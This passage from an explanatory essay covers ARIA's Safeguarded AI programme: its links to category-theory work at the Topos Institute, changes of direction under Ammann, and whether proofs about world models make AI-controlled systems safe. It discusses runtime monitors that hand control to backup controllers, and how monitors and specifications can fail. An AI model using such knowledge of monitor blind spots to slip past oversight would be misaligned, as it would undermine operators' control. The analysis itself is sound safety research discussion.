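Brendan Fong, who wrote the textbook with Spivak, runs the Topos Institute, where Spivak went to work after MIT. In the blog post *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) writes that the institute now has a UK branch funded mostly by ARIA. Myers works there and leads one of the programme's theory projects. In his thesis, Dalrymple also asks for models built within a "doctrine of dynamical systems", and Myers used the term "dynamical system doctrine" in 2020 for a general notion of system.

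Myers and Sophie Libkind have since developed a general framework for building systems out of smaller parts, which they present in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025). The framework has become central to the programme, but it also has other sources. Baez traces some of its inspiration to his own mathematics of open systems, which he and others have used to model epidemics.

The book is connected to Safeguarded AI mainly through Myers and the Topos Institute. Dalrymple's goal of a common generalization of many existing modeling languages is also close to the "big tent" that Schultz and Spivak had in mind. These connections don't show that the programme uses the interval domain or the book's logic, and calling the book a foundation of the programme would overstate its role.

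### What has changed since 2024

The programme started with many theory teams, each working on its own formalism, and Myers was supposed to integrate the results. Dalrymple narrowed the plan in November 2025, according to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on another of Baez's blogs. All but a few teams left the main project and could work on whatever they wanted. The main project kept software for programming with category theory, the double operadic theory, and example applications. Myers, Libkind, Matteo Capucci and others were due to write a 300-page account of the whole setup by September 2026.

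Baez warns that his report may contain errors, and ARIA's own list gives a somewhat different impression, with 15 of its 22 theory projects marked active and 7 closed. The two accounts are compatible if most of the active teams still have their grants but no longer contribute to the core.

By May 2026 Ammann had taken over as director. Her thesis gives two reasons for a change of course. AI had progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to tools for modeling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead, with cybersecurity as its first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

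In a comment on Baez's post, Capucci, who leads one of the theory projects, calls the work "next-gen control theory". He says that much of the toolkit combines existing things, and that the novelty is mostly in doing all of them at once. His description seems fair, and it explains why a theory of contracts for aircraft and furnaces would be relevant.

### Does a proof about a model make anyone safe?

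The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers only the model. A grid controller may be provably safe in a model that omits a fault in the telephone network its operators rely on. Harm is also hard to define. A specification that rules out only blackouts permits a controller that prevents them by cutting off a hospital's power.

Dalrymple takes the objection seriously and lists the claim that real-world safety is impossible to specify as the first one the programme should challenge. He argues that a specification has to describe what happens in the world, not only the AI's inputs and outputs, so teams of people must be able to read and audit the world model. AI systems would help domain experts write the models, since the world is too complicated for anyone to list in advance everything that could matter.

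Another part of the reply is that nobody has to define harm in general to certify a controller for one grid. Dalrymple, whom Baez quotes, wants AI to develop special-purpose agents with guarantees "relative to specific contexts of use". Ammann adds that a specification can compare outcomes with what would happen if the system did nothing. She also proposes monitoring during operation, so that if observations stop fitting the model, the operators get a warning and a simpler backup controller can take over.

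These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Auditors can miss what the modelers missed, particularly if they have the same training. A monitor helps only if the failure affects something it measures, early enough for someone to act. Even Dalrymple's infinite family of starting conditions contains only the "plausible" ones, and someone has to decide which those are. Ammann acknowledges the basic point, writing that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions.

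Still, the objection is weaker for software, where the code itself supplies much of the model. Ammann cites a US defense programme, HACMS, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. A weather-dependent power grid has no source code, so its model is much more open to doubt.

### What cheap proofs change

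Until recently, a second objection was the effort that proofs require. That effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the software being proved correct, and the book's logic has a similar problem because it is undecidable.

AI has changed this quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). They succeeded even though ordinary mathematics, like the book's theory, is undecidable. If someone put the theory into a proof assistant, there is no obvious reason why AI could not find proofs in it too, including for systems far larger than the one that Speranzon and colleagues worked through by hand. Such agents also seem suited to formalizing the theory.

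Being able to prove things easily about a model doesn't make the model accurate. One assumption in the heating example is that the room loses at most a tenth of a degree per minute. An AI could prove in seconds that the room never gets colder than 17 degrees, but the proof would be worthless if someone left a window open in January and the room cooled faster. Similarly, a proof checker would have missed the miscounted Trues in Spivak's 2016 grant proposal if the mistake had been in the description of the first machine instead of the conclusion, because the proof would have been valid for the machine as described.
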